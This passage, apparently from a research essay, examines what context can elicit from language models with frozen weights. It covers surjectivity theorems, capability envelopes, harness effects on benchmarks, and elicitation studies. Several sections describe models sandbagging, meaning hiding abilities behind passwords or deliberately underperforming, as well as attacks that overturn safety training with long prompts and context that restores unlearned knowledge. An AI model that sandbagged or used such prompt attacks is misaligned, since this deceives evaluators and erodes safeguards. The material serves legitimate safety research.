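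For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. An input x gives the desired output y if x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, where M is a bound on the length of f(LN(x)). It therefore maps a ball of that radius into itself, so by the theorem the equation has a solution. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, because one can work backwards from the last layer's output to the first layer's input.

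Further training does not affect this argument. Safety training changes f, but f(LN(x)) is still bounded and x still passes through the residual connection.

Without that connection, the same components can fail to be surjective. ReLU, a common function inside MLPs, replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the weights leading to one output of a two-layer ReLU network are positive, that output can never fall below a constant. GeLU, a smoother alternative, has the same problem. Softmax attention fails for some weights because a token attends less to itself as its vector grows longer, so making the input larger doesn't make the output larger. In all three cases, the failing weights take up a positive volume, so they are not negligible exceptions. Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, is almost always surjective.

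The whole stack of layers moves a vector by at most some constant C, which makes a single step of generation surjective but prevents two steps from being surjective. Suppose a model outputs a vector b₁, receives b₁ directly as its next input, and then outputs b₂. Then b₂ must lie within a distance C of b₁. If C is 3 in the single-number example, a first output of 10 rules out a second output above 13 or below 7. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that no transformer of this design is surjective over two steps, whatever its weights.

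This negative result does not rule out any pair of words. A real language model converts b₁ into a token and feeds back the stored vector for that token. For every possible second token, there may be a suitable b₂ within a distance C of that vector.

### From vectors to tokens

The surjectivity theorem allows any vector as the input at each position, whereas someone typing a prompt can choose only from V stored vectors. In the single-number example, some input between 7 and 13 gives an output of 10. If the only permitted inputs are 0, 5 and 20, none of them may give an output close to 10. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems do not apply directly to attacks that use ordinary prompts.

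In the coin experiment by Genewein and colleagues, freely chosen vectors succeeded, but every prompt of six actual flips fell short.

On the output side, a model only has to produce a vector that gives the right token the highest score, not one exact vector. A token's score is the dot product of the output vector b with the token's stored vector h. If h has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector, a long enough b in the direction of h brings that token's probability as close to 1 as desired.

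A token may be impossible to make likely if no direction of the model's output vector gives it the highest score. Suppose the output is a single number b, and three tokens have the stored values 1, 2 and 3, so their scores are b, 2b and 3b. The third token scores highest if b is positive, and the first if b is negative. The probability of the middle token is 1/(e⁻ᵇ + 1 + eᵇ), which never exceeds one third in any context, because the context affects only b. So frozen weights can keep a token from ever reaching a threshold of 50%, even though softmax always gives it some probability. The stored vectors in real models have hundreds or thousands of entries, which leaves much more room for each token to have a direction in which it scores highest.

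Jiang and Haghtalab tested their theorem on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They took 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025 and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. For each text, they used gradient descent to find input vectors that made the network's last layer produce it. This worked for all 45 texts and took about ten seconds per token. GPT-2 cannot have trained on the articles, so Jiang and Haghtalab warn against treating a model's ability to output a text as proof that the text was in its training data, especially when the inputs are unusual.

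However, the researchers fitted a separate vector for every output token, and each vector could simply encode the token they wanted at that position. This is more like giving a model a text to repeat than getting it to write something new.

Surjectivity is therefore different from capability. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective. It could output a correct proof of any provable theorem, but only if given that proof as input. Similarly, an attacker who relies on surjectivity alone has to know the harmful text in advance. In practice, partial knowledge can be enough, because getting a model to begin its reply a certain way can make it more likely to continue with information the attacker did not have.

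The theorem is closer to practice in robotics, where the inputs are continuous. Jiang and Haghtalab extended it to a transformer robot controller that reads its observations and past actions in alternation. They proved that almost any sequence of actions follows from some sequence of observations. This avoids the problem with two-step text generation, because a new observation arrives before every action. An attacker may also know which actions to aim for, such as the path that would crash a drone into an object. But the proof allows observations with arbitrarily large values, while a camera's pixel values have a fixed maximum.

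### Prompts as programs

Selecting a policy that handles every later input is harder than producing one output. Several papers have proved that a prompt can select such a policy if the weights are designed for that purpose.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a single transformer with fixed weights that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. For each function, the same prompt works for inputs of any length.

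The prompt is a program for a simple machine that has two tapes of 0s and 1s. The machine can move one cell left or right, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain digit, and halt. For example, four instructions are enough to add one to a number written as a row of 1s:

1. Move right.
2. If the cell holds a 1, go back to instruction 1.
3. Write a 1.
4. Halt.

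The program is the same length however long the row is, so it can't be a list of answers. The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and writes down each step as text. It can reconstruct what is on the tapes by reading this record, so the weights don't have to change. A function that takes t steps on a standard multi-tape machine needs at most on the order of t log t written steps. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that without written steps, transformers cannot even compute the parity of a string of bits.

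This transformer's family of policies includes every deterministic policy that a computer could carry out. An evaluator would learn as little about its behavior from knowing that its weights are frozen as about a laptop's behavior from knowing that it still has its original processor. Only the limit on prompt length would restrict the transformer's behavior, since prompts of k tokens can select at most V^k programs.

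But the researchers designed these weights by hand. They also assumed exact arithmetic and unlimited room for the written record, and replaced softmax in the attention layers with a rule that attends only to the highest-scoring tokens.

Hu and colleagues (2026) kept softmax in their construction. *DeepThink* (2026) describes it as a model with fixed weights that can approximately imitate any algorithm from a finite library, with the prompt specifying which one. Before setting the weights, the designer must choose the class of functions, the accuracy and the number of operations that a prompt can chain together. The guarantee holds only within those limits, whereas the transformer of Qiu and colleagues can run programs that nobody had thought of when they built it.

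*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a prompt length that is sufficient for a transformer to approximate a function to within a given error. The prompt describes a second, "virtual" neural network, which the transformer simulates layer by layer. For a function of n variables that can be differentiated β times, the length is proportional to (1/error)^(n/2β). When β = 1, halving the error multiplies this length by four for a function of four variables and by sixteen for a function of eight. The prompts consist of freely chosen vectors, and the model takes its own output vectors directly as input instead of sampling tokens.

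In each of these constructions, the transformer can follow programs because someone built that ability into its weights. Like the theorems on fixed-weight learning, these proofs do not show whether ordinary training produces such weights.

### A universal computer from a trained model

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) makes a similar claim about a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The argument uses a Lag system, a model of computation from the 1960s that operates on a string of symbols. At each step, the system looks up a rule for the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If every rule copies the first symbol, ABC becomes BCA and then CAB, so the string acts as a rotating memory. With other rules, the system can calculate as the string rotates.

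The researchers proved that 2,027 rules, each triggered by two symbols, are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written in its input. They then developed a single system prompt with which Gemini, under greedy decoding, applied every rule correctly. Testing the rules one by one is enough because each step depends on only two symbols, so if every rule always works, a computation of any length works too.

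This is stronger evidence about real models than a hand-built network provides, but it depends on software outside the model. In normal use, a model's next token goes directly after the text it has just read. Here, the software gives the model two symbols from the front of a long string and adds the model's answer to the end. The software also provides the unlimited memory that universal computation needs.

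The argument assumes that the model always responds to the same two symbols in the same way. The experiment by Thinking Machines showed that greedy decoding on real servers does not guarantee this. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a computation of a million steps would have about a 63% chance of at least one error.

Gemini only applies a table of rules here, which is easier than most of what people ask of it. The system can carry out complex computations because Gemini applies those rules a huge number of times to a program that someone else has written. A suitable program could make the system play excellent chess, but as with the copying prompt, the expertise would have to come from the person who supplies the input. The system's play would therefore be almost no evidence of how well Gemini plays when a user simply asks for a move.

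### Finding the context

A proof that a context exists does not provide a practical way to find it. Trying every ten-token prompt for Falcon-7b at a rate of a billion per second would take more than 10³¹ years. Bhargava and colleagues' search was far quicker because, for all but the shortest prompts, it used the network's gradients to decide which changes to try. It found prompts for nearly half of the evenly chosen targets, though it was not guaranteed to find any.

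Jiang and Haghtalab make a similar point about security. Finding the right input may be intractable in the worst case, but an attacker needs to succeed only some of the time, and the number of successful attacks on real models suggests that computing power is rarely the obstacle. They treat surjectivity as further evidence that safety training is not enough on its own. For text models, the attacks are better evidence because, unlike the theorem, they use actual tokens. A developer can also restrict outputs without changing the weights. A filter can block a harmful reply after the model generates it, and Soatto and colleagues suggest designing the sampling process to steer away from undesirable outputs.

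We can also know that a context exists without knowing how often people will use it by chance. Suppose one model deletes a user's files only after one meaningless ten-token prompt, while another does so after one in every thousand ordinary requests to tidy a folder. Deletion is in both models' reachable sets. If each model receives a million ordinary tidying requests a day, the second will delete files about a thousand times, while the first will probably never do so unless someone searches for the prompt.

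## What stays out of reach on a realistic budget

Useful behavior can be as hard to find as the one meaningless prompt that makes a model delete files. Some context may lead a model to a new proof, but a mathematician with an afternoon and $50 to spend needs to know what the model can do within those limits.

A model's capability envelope is the best score that its fixed weights can give on each task within a budget, B. For a task T, it is

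E(T, B) = max S(T; c, u, n) over all choices of c, u and n that cost at most B

Here c is the context, u is the set of tools, n is the number of attempts, and S is the average score they give. A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so E never falls as B rises.

The envelope is only meaningful for a stated budget B. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With the same weights and prompt, the chance of success is 0.1% for one attempt, 63% for 1,000 attempts, and more than 99.99% for 10,000. A user who already has the solution can also get the model to copy it, which raises the score to 100%. With an unlimited budget, the envelope would therefore be close to perfect on almost any task with a written answer.

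The copying example also shows why B has to include human work as well as computation. If an expert spends a week writing the context, that week counts toward B, and so does the work of choosing the best attempt when no program can check the attempts.

### Computation per token

The weights limit how much computation a model does for each token, because every token passes through a fixed number of layers. A longer context gives each layer more to process but adds no layers, so it does not allow a longer chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

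A prompt might describe five cups with a ball under one of them, list the swaps a player makes, and ask where the ball ends up. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if its gates can count how many of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that following an arbitrarily long list of swaps lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no set of weights lets a transformer of fixed size answer correctly in a single pass for lists of every length.

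The model can get around this by writing down the ball's position after each swap. Every written token sends the computation through all the layers again, and the next pass can read the result of the last one. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps as the number of written steps grows with n, the length of the input:

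- With about log n steps, transformers can do only slightly more than with none.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, they can recognise every regular language. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, and they include the cup game.
- With a number of steps that grows as a power of n, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

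The last two results require a small change to how the transformer normalises its inputs. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they do not predict how many swaps a particular model can follow before it makes mistakes. A large enough transformer could handle any fixed number of swaps in one pass. As with the universality theorems, training may not find the weights that the proofs describe.

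One reason to count written reasoning as part of the budget is that a model may fail a task when a test demands an immediate one-word answer, but succeed when the test allows 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Targets that prompting cannot reach

More reasoning does not help if no prompt can put the model in the right starting state. Genewein and colleagues included such a target in their coin experiments. They tried to adapt the same networks, which had trained on coins of every bias, to a game with only two coins. One coin lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Someone picks one at random and flips it repeatedly.

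An ideal predictor for this game starts with even odds between the coins. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After five heads and five tails, the odds are even again, so the predicted probability of heads is 1/2. One more head makes the odds 4 to 1 and raises the prediction to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network trained on coins of every bias treats the same ten flips as evidence that the coin is roughly fair. Another head raises its prediction only to 7/13, or about 0.54, by Laplace's rule.

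To play the two-coin game well, the network would need a prompt that left probability on biases near 20% and 80% and nowhere in between. No sequence of flips can do this, because after h heads and t tails, the probability of a coin with bias τ is proportional to τʰ(1 − τ)ᵗ. This curve never has more than one peak, and further flips make the peak narrower. A prompt can therefore concentrate the probability around one coin, but can't split it between only two very different coins.

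The experiment agreed with the theory. On the two-coin game, none of the prefixes tested reached the optimum, including soft prompts, the freely tuned vectors that had worked for a single coin. Soft prompts improved the predictions but still fell short when lengthened from 6 vectors to 25. Retraining all of the weights reached the optimum. So did LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources and trains only a small addition to each of a transformer's attention matrices. Both methods permanently change the network, which may then do worse on the coins it originally learned.

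The result depends on the network's training data. Genewein and colleagues show that an ideal predictor can stay undecided if its prior already has two separate peaks or a gap in the middle. They also describe an artificial kind of training in which each sequence opens with a short program that specifies a mixture of coins. A prompt could then select any such mixture by including its program. A chatbot may be closer to this case than to the small networks, because its training text includes descriptions of games of chance, and a user could tell it about the two coins. The experiment therefore doesn't show that large language models would fail at this game.

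Genewein and colleagues identify a separate limit for tasks that are substantially new. In the Bayesian account, a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the context contains. For example, an ideal predictor trained only on coins has no hypothesis in which the order of the flips matters, so it cannot learn to predict a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. After 100 alternating flips, Laplace's rule still gives heads a probability of 51/102, or 1/2, although a person would have noticed the pattern long before.

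Behavior is new in this sense only if it differs in kind from anything in training. A coin with a bias of 0.2371 would not count, even if no training coin had exactly that bias, because the network can interpolate between coins with similar biases. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what counts as new for a large language model, because nobody knows the training distribution in enough detail and the model may be able to combine things it has learned.

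Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) reached a similar conclusion from the transformer's arithmetic in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* They studied prefix-tuning, which places tuned vectors in front of the text inside the network. Suppose one prefix vector takes a share α of a token's attention and contributes a vector v. If the attention layer would have produced t without the prefix, it now produces

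αv + (1 − α)t

The prefix adds a vector in the direction of v and shrinks all other contributions by the same factor. If the token attended three times as much to one word as to another before, it still does. So the prefix cannot change how the token divides its attention among the words of the text within that layer. It can do so indirectly in later layers, because it changes their inputs.

Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer only to sort numbers in ascending order, and could not then prefix-tune it to sort them in descending order. When they trained a model on several tasks, a prefix could select one of them. They concluded that methods like prefix-tuning can elicit skills a model already has but "may not be able to learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", a passage that Genewein and colleagues quote.

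### Steering simple properties of text

An ordinary request may not produce a behavior even when some prompt can. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, measured how well users could steer three small chatbots toward simple properties of text. The chatbots, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, have three to four billion parameters each.

In the main experiment, the user asked for a story at a given level of formality, from 0% to 100%. A separate neural network scored the story's formality. An automatic reply then told the chatbot whether the story was too formal or too informal, gave the requested and actual scores, and the chatbot tried again, for up to five turns in total. The researchers repeated this with many randomly chosen requests and many conversation openings. They call a level of formality controllable if the user can get within 10 percentage points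 of it from at least 90% of the openings.

This standard is generous because the level of formality requested doesn't have to match the level produced. If users could get a story with 30% formality only by asking for 10%, the 30% level would still count as reached.

Without examples in the prompt, none of the three chatbots was controllable over the full range of formality within five turns, and all tended to write too formally. With five examples of stories and their scores, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback often caused the chatbots to overshoot the target, so that a story that was too formal was followed by one that was too informal.

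Success on one property did not predict success on another. Cheng and colleagues also asked for sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters. Even with five examples, the controllable share of this range was 61% for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B, which had done best on formality. When asked for long words, Qwen tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Yet Qwen was fully controllable when asked for an odd or even number, and Gemma was not.

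SmolLM3-3B had high average accuracy on odd and even numbers but was not controllable. A high average can hide a group of conversation openings after which one of the two answers hardly ever appears. This matters in a product where users' earlier conversations vary widely.

Cheng and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were easier to steer. But when given no examples, the largest version still missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for choosing a level at random. They did not test the much larger models that most people use.

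The failures depend on both the model and the method used to steer it. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that each chatbot could produce very formal and very informal stories with some input, so both extremes were reachable. But plain requests and automatic feedback did not reliably produce them. They point out that the results apply only to the requests, openings and scoring method they chose, and that a better prompt might succeed. The user would have to find that prompt, though, and the search would count toward the budget.

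### Knowledge supplied in the context

Context is much more powerful when it supplies information a model can combine with skills it already has. An early demonstration used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia. Almost no Kalamang text exists online, so a language model learns next to nothing about the language in training. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models material from a linguist's grammar, a word list and example sentences with translations.

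The chrF metric scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shares with a reference translation. On this metric, the best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as that person.

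Given a grammar book, models with frozen weights got much better at Kalamang, but mostly by using the book's examples rather than learning the rules from its explanations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the explanations from the translated sentences and found that almost all of the benefit came from the sentences.

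*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, is a harder test of learning from context. Experts wrote 500 contexts with information that was unlikely to have appeared in models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country, the rules of a new game or the manual for a fictional product. The contexts come with 1,899 tasks, which have about 17 requirements each on average, and a model solves a task only if it meets all of them.

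Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The gap between 1% and 23.7% is a fairly direct measure of how much the context widened GPT-5.1's range of behaviors. GPT-5.1 failed the remaining 76% even though the context contained all the necessary information.

The strict scoring may make these failures look worse than they are. If a model met each of 17 requirements 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only about 24% of the time. But some of the failures are serious. In one task, the model had a manual for programming delivery drones, and a user asked for an urgent delivery using a function that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required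 and didn't specify which drone to send or where.

Dou and colleagues found that more than half of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the context, and more than 60% misapplied something in it. Many did both. All the models did worse on longer inputs, and worse when they had to work out a law from experimental data than when the context stated the rules. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

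*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve existing methods of presenting context gave only limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt. The study also traced the tasks' requirements back to their contexts. The contexts contained the source for 95.5% of the requirements, usually as an explicit statement, and only 0.4% could not be derived from the context at all.

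Stronger models have since replaced the ten that Dou and colleagues tested, so 23.7% is an outdated estimate of the best current performance. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a newer companion benchmark that uses messy chat logs and scattered notes instead of orderly documents. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, a secondhand account of the results, reports that GPT-5.5 scored highest of twelve models on it, with 22.2%.

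Developers can try to make a trained model safer through unlearning, which adjusts the weights until the model no longer answers questions about a topic. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this is not enough, because a user can put the missing knowledge back through the context. For example, a model that has lost all knowledge of a disease may still understand anatomy and infection. If a user pastes in an encyclopedia article about the disease, the model can answer questions about it almost as well as it could before unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

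For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to exclude text about dangerous biology. The models performed normally on unrelated subjects and knew little about the filtered one. They also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. But they could still use such information when it appeared in the context, and a search tool in the harness could supply it.

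The same weights can therefore show a narrow range of behaviors on a topic when the harness is closed and a wider range when it can search the web. The filtering may still be worthwhile because it makes the behavior harder to reach, though how much harder depends on what is available elsewhere. A would-be misuser has to find the right documents, and CL-bench results suggest that models often mishandle complicated information they have just been given.

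### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 provides a recent example of how a harness can change a model's measured range of behaviors. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. Untrained members of the public can solve all of the games.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part.

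OpenAI ran the games again, this time retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction, which summarises old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, the score, which compares how many moves the model and human players need, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible because it uses these settings in training and in its own products.

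ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's next flagship with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the scores on a partly private set of games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

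| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

A budget of $20,000 would have covered the run that scored 99.9%, but none of the complete runs in the Standard harness. Testing only the Standard harness would have given a best score of 62.7%. Testing it only at low effort would have given 17.5%, which is lower than the model scored with no extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter with reasoning turned off beat the Standard harness at maximum reasoning by 34 points.

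That article's headline goes too far. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the new model made a large difference with the harness held constant. The Next Web itself warns against the most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because it combines the effects of a new model and a new harness.

For ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares companies' models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would rule out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, which in effect means stating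 B.

ARC Prize's third harness let Astra write and run its own code. Astra wrote maze solvers, programs that predicted how guards would move, and checks that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no such help. Combined performance is the right measure for an envelope if the model's users can give it the same tools.

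### Abilities that testers fail to find

Elicitation, the search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance, can give only a lower estimate of the envelope. If a tester tries 100 configurations, the best of them scores no higher than the best one the budget allows. The Standard harness scores for GPT-6 Astra were accurate, but they were more than 37 points below what the same weights could do at a lower cost.

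Testers usually cannot tell how far their results fall short of what a model can do, because they have no independent measure of its full ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes a way around this. The researchers deliberately hid abilities by training models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then measure the hidden ability with the password and see how much of it they could recover without the password.

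A few high-quality examples of correct work were often enough to unlock an ability if the researchers fine-tuned the model on them rather than only putting them in a prompt. Fine-tuning on one task could also unlock abilities on other tasks, even ones behind a different password. When the researchers had no correct examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less dependably. That is a problem when testing for abilities that exceed the testers' own, because nobody can then write correct examples.

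With a password, the difficulty of finding the right context also depends on what the searcher already knows. The person who chose the password can reach the full ability with a few tokens, while someone else may have to search through more possible prompts than any computer could try. Two people with the same budget can therefore get different ranges of behavior from the same frozen weights.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues later made the abilities harder to recover by using a training method that disrupts the model's internal representations when the password is absent. Well-designed prompts still brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. A tester who relied on prompts would have badly underestimated the model's programming ability.

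*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed another advantage, knowing in advance that a model was underperforming on purpose. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on certain tests, and a second team could not reliably work out which ones. A model that convincingly imitated a weaker one gave answers that looked just like a weaker model's. Prompting did not reliably restore full performance, but fine-tuning with only a single correct example of the task consistently did.

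One example could hardly have taught the model the whole skill, so the ability was almost certainly already in the weights. But fine-tuning sometimes also improved the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

In these experiments, researchers used a known method to hide abilities in fairly small models, so the results do not show how often ordinary training hides abilities by accident. Testers who rely on prompting keep the weights frozen but can miss an ability the model has. Fine-tuning finds more, but the altered model may be able to do things that no prompt could get from the original. In the two-coin game, changing the weights gave a level of performance that none of the prefixes had reached, so a tester who used the fine-tuned score to estimate the frozen network's envelope would have overestimated it.

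## How much context it takes to overturn a trained default

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior permanently, but someone who can only write prompts has to start from the trained behavior in every conversation. Developers rely on this when they train a chatbot to stay polite, refuse certain requests, or direct a person in crisis to a helpline. These behaviors are defaults, which the chatbot shows unless something in the context outweighs them. If context acts as evidence about how to behave, as the Bayesian account holds, we can estimate how much evidence it takes to overturn a default.

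### The same odds in every new conversation

Suppose a chatbot with frozen weights can be either polite or rude, and the odds of rudeness are 1 to 1,000,000 at the start of a conversation. These prior odds depend only on the weights and the system prompt, so they are the same for every user unless a memory feature adds text from an earlier conversation.

Within a conversation, each message multiplies the odds by some factor. The factor is how many times more likely that message would be in a conversation with a rude assistant than in one with a polite assistant. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

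log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the evidence from each message

The prior odds that the assistant is rude are about one to a million, which is −13.8 in natural log units, or nats. A curt message that is 1.65 times as likely with a rude assistant adds 0.5 nats, so about 28 such messages bring the posterior odds to even.

The chatbot changes quite suddenly around that point. The probability of rudeness is below 1% after 18 messages and above 99% after 38. A tester who always stopped after ten messages would find the chatbot rude in about one conversation in 6,700.

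Now suppose the developer retrains the chatbot and makes rudeness a thousand times rarer at the start, with odds of 1 to 1,000,000,000. The log prior odds fall to −20.7, and it takes about 42 messages to reach even odds, only 14 more than before. The retraining looks very successful in the ten-message test, where rudeness becomes almost exactly a thousand times rarer, but it makes practically no difference in a conversation of 60 messages.

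This calculation assumes that messages are independent, so that each one adds 0.5 nats. Real messages overlap, so 28 complaints from a user about the same late parcel supply less evidence than 28 independent messages would. The calculation also assumes that all the evidence points the same way. If one message in four were friendly enough to count for 0.5 nats in the other direction, reaching even odds would take about 56 messages. The calculation leaves out the chatbot's own replies, which are also part of the history. Finally, it assumes that retraining changes the prior odds but not the effect of each message.

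### Behavior expectation bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem with the same logarithm at its center. Their framework, behavior expectation bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behavior, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it produces. They then write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of two components:

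P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The theorem also assumes that, however much text P₋ has already produced, the log-probability of its next sentence is higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β nats on average. Finally, it assumes that the average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt.

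Under these assumptions, for any small number ε, some prompt pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The length of this prompt, in sentences, is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If α is one in a million, β is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 35 sentences. The log 1/α term accounts for 28 of them, as in the chatbot example, and making α a thousand times smaller adds another 14. Under this theorem, a long enough prompt exists however small α is, so a developer would have to remove the bad component altogether to rule out such a prompt.

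The surjectivity theorems showed only that a suitable input exists. Wolf and colleagues also show how long it has to be. With one more assumption about how much the evidence varies between sentences, they show that such prompts are not rare.

Several common safeguards increase the required length without making it infinite. A system prompt that encourages good behavior increases the required length roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. A company can generate n replies and show the user only the best-behaved one, which adds (log n)/β sentences. With β at 0.5, choosing from 1,000 replies adds 14 sentences, the same as making α a thousand times smaller. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write enough to offset them as well.

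Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, using mild traits such as agreeableness. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real network, so they fine-tuned a copy of the chatbot to be disagreeable as a stand-in. Their fitted curve predicted that about three sentences of disagreeable text would overturn the default, which is roughly what happened. Adding the chatbot's usual system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

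Their estimates of log 1/α ranged from 18 to 30, and their estimates of β from 5 to 20 nats per sentence. At the top of the first range, the bad component has a prior weight of about one in ten trillion, which three sentences at 10 nats each are enough to offset. The 0.5 nats in the chatbot example might be realistic for a conversation that only hints at rudeness. Text that is openly typical of the unwanted behavior can carry many times more evidence.

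Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chatbot than in the model before its safety training. They suggest that the training makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinctive, so less text is needed to bring it back. If training cut α from one in a million to one in a billion and raised β from 1 to 5, for example, the log 1/α term would fall from 14 sentences to about 4. Their suggestion remains a conjecture and rests on stand-ins for the real components.

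### Objections to the mixture

Splitting a model into a good and a bad component requires no assumptions, because any probability distribution can be divided into a part with a higher average score and a part with a lower one. But the theorem assumes that the two parts stay different for as long as the text continues, which is much harder to justify.

The second assumption requires P₋ to remain bad after every possible prompt, including an apology or a change of subject. Few speakers in a model's training text are so consistently bad. A character who is rude on one page may be kind on the next, and the assumption fails if P₋ describes such a character. The gap between P₋ and P₊ may also shrink as the text gets longer. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the required length would then no longer follow the simple logarithm.

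Softmax gives every rude sentence a probability above zero, but this doesn't show that a model has a component that stays rude. A model could have a tiny chance of producing each rude sentence and still return to politeness straight afterwards, whatever the user wrote.

Wolf and colleagues also score each sentence separately, so their scoring can miss a dangerous set of instructions whose sentences each look harmless. They mention this limitation and suggest scoring longer passages, which would change the values of α and β. They also leave to future work the question of how far real models decompose into components like these. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on a model having a persistently bad component, and the Llama 2 experiment makes this plausible for a couple of traits in one fairly small model.

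### Fitting the curve to real models

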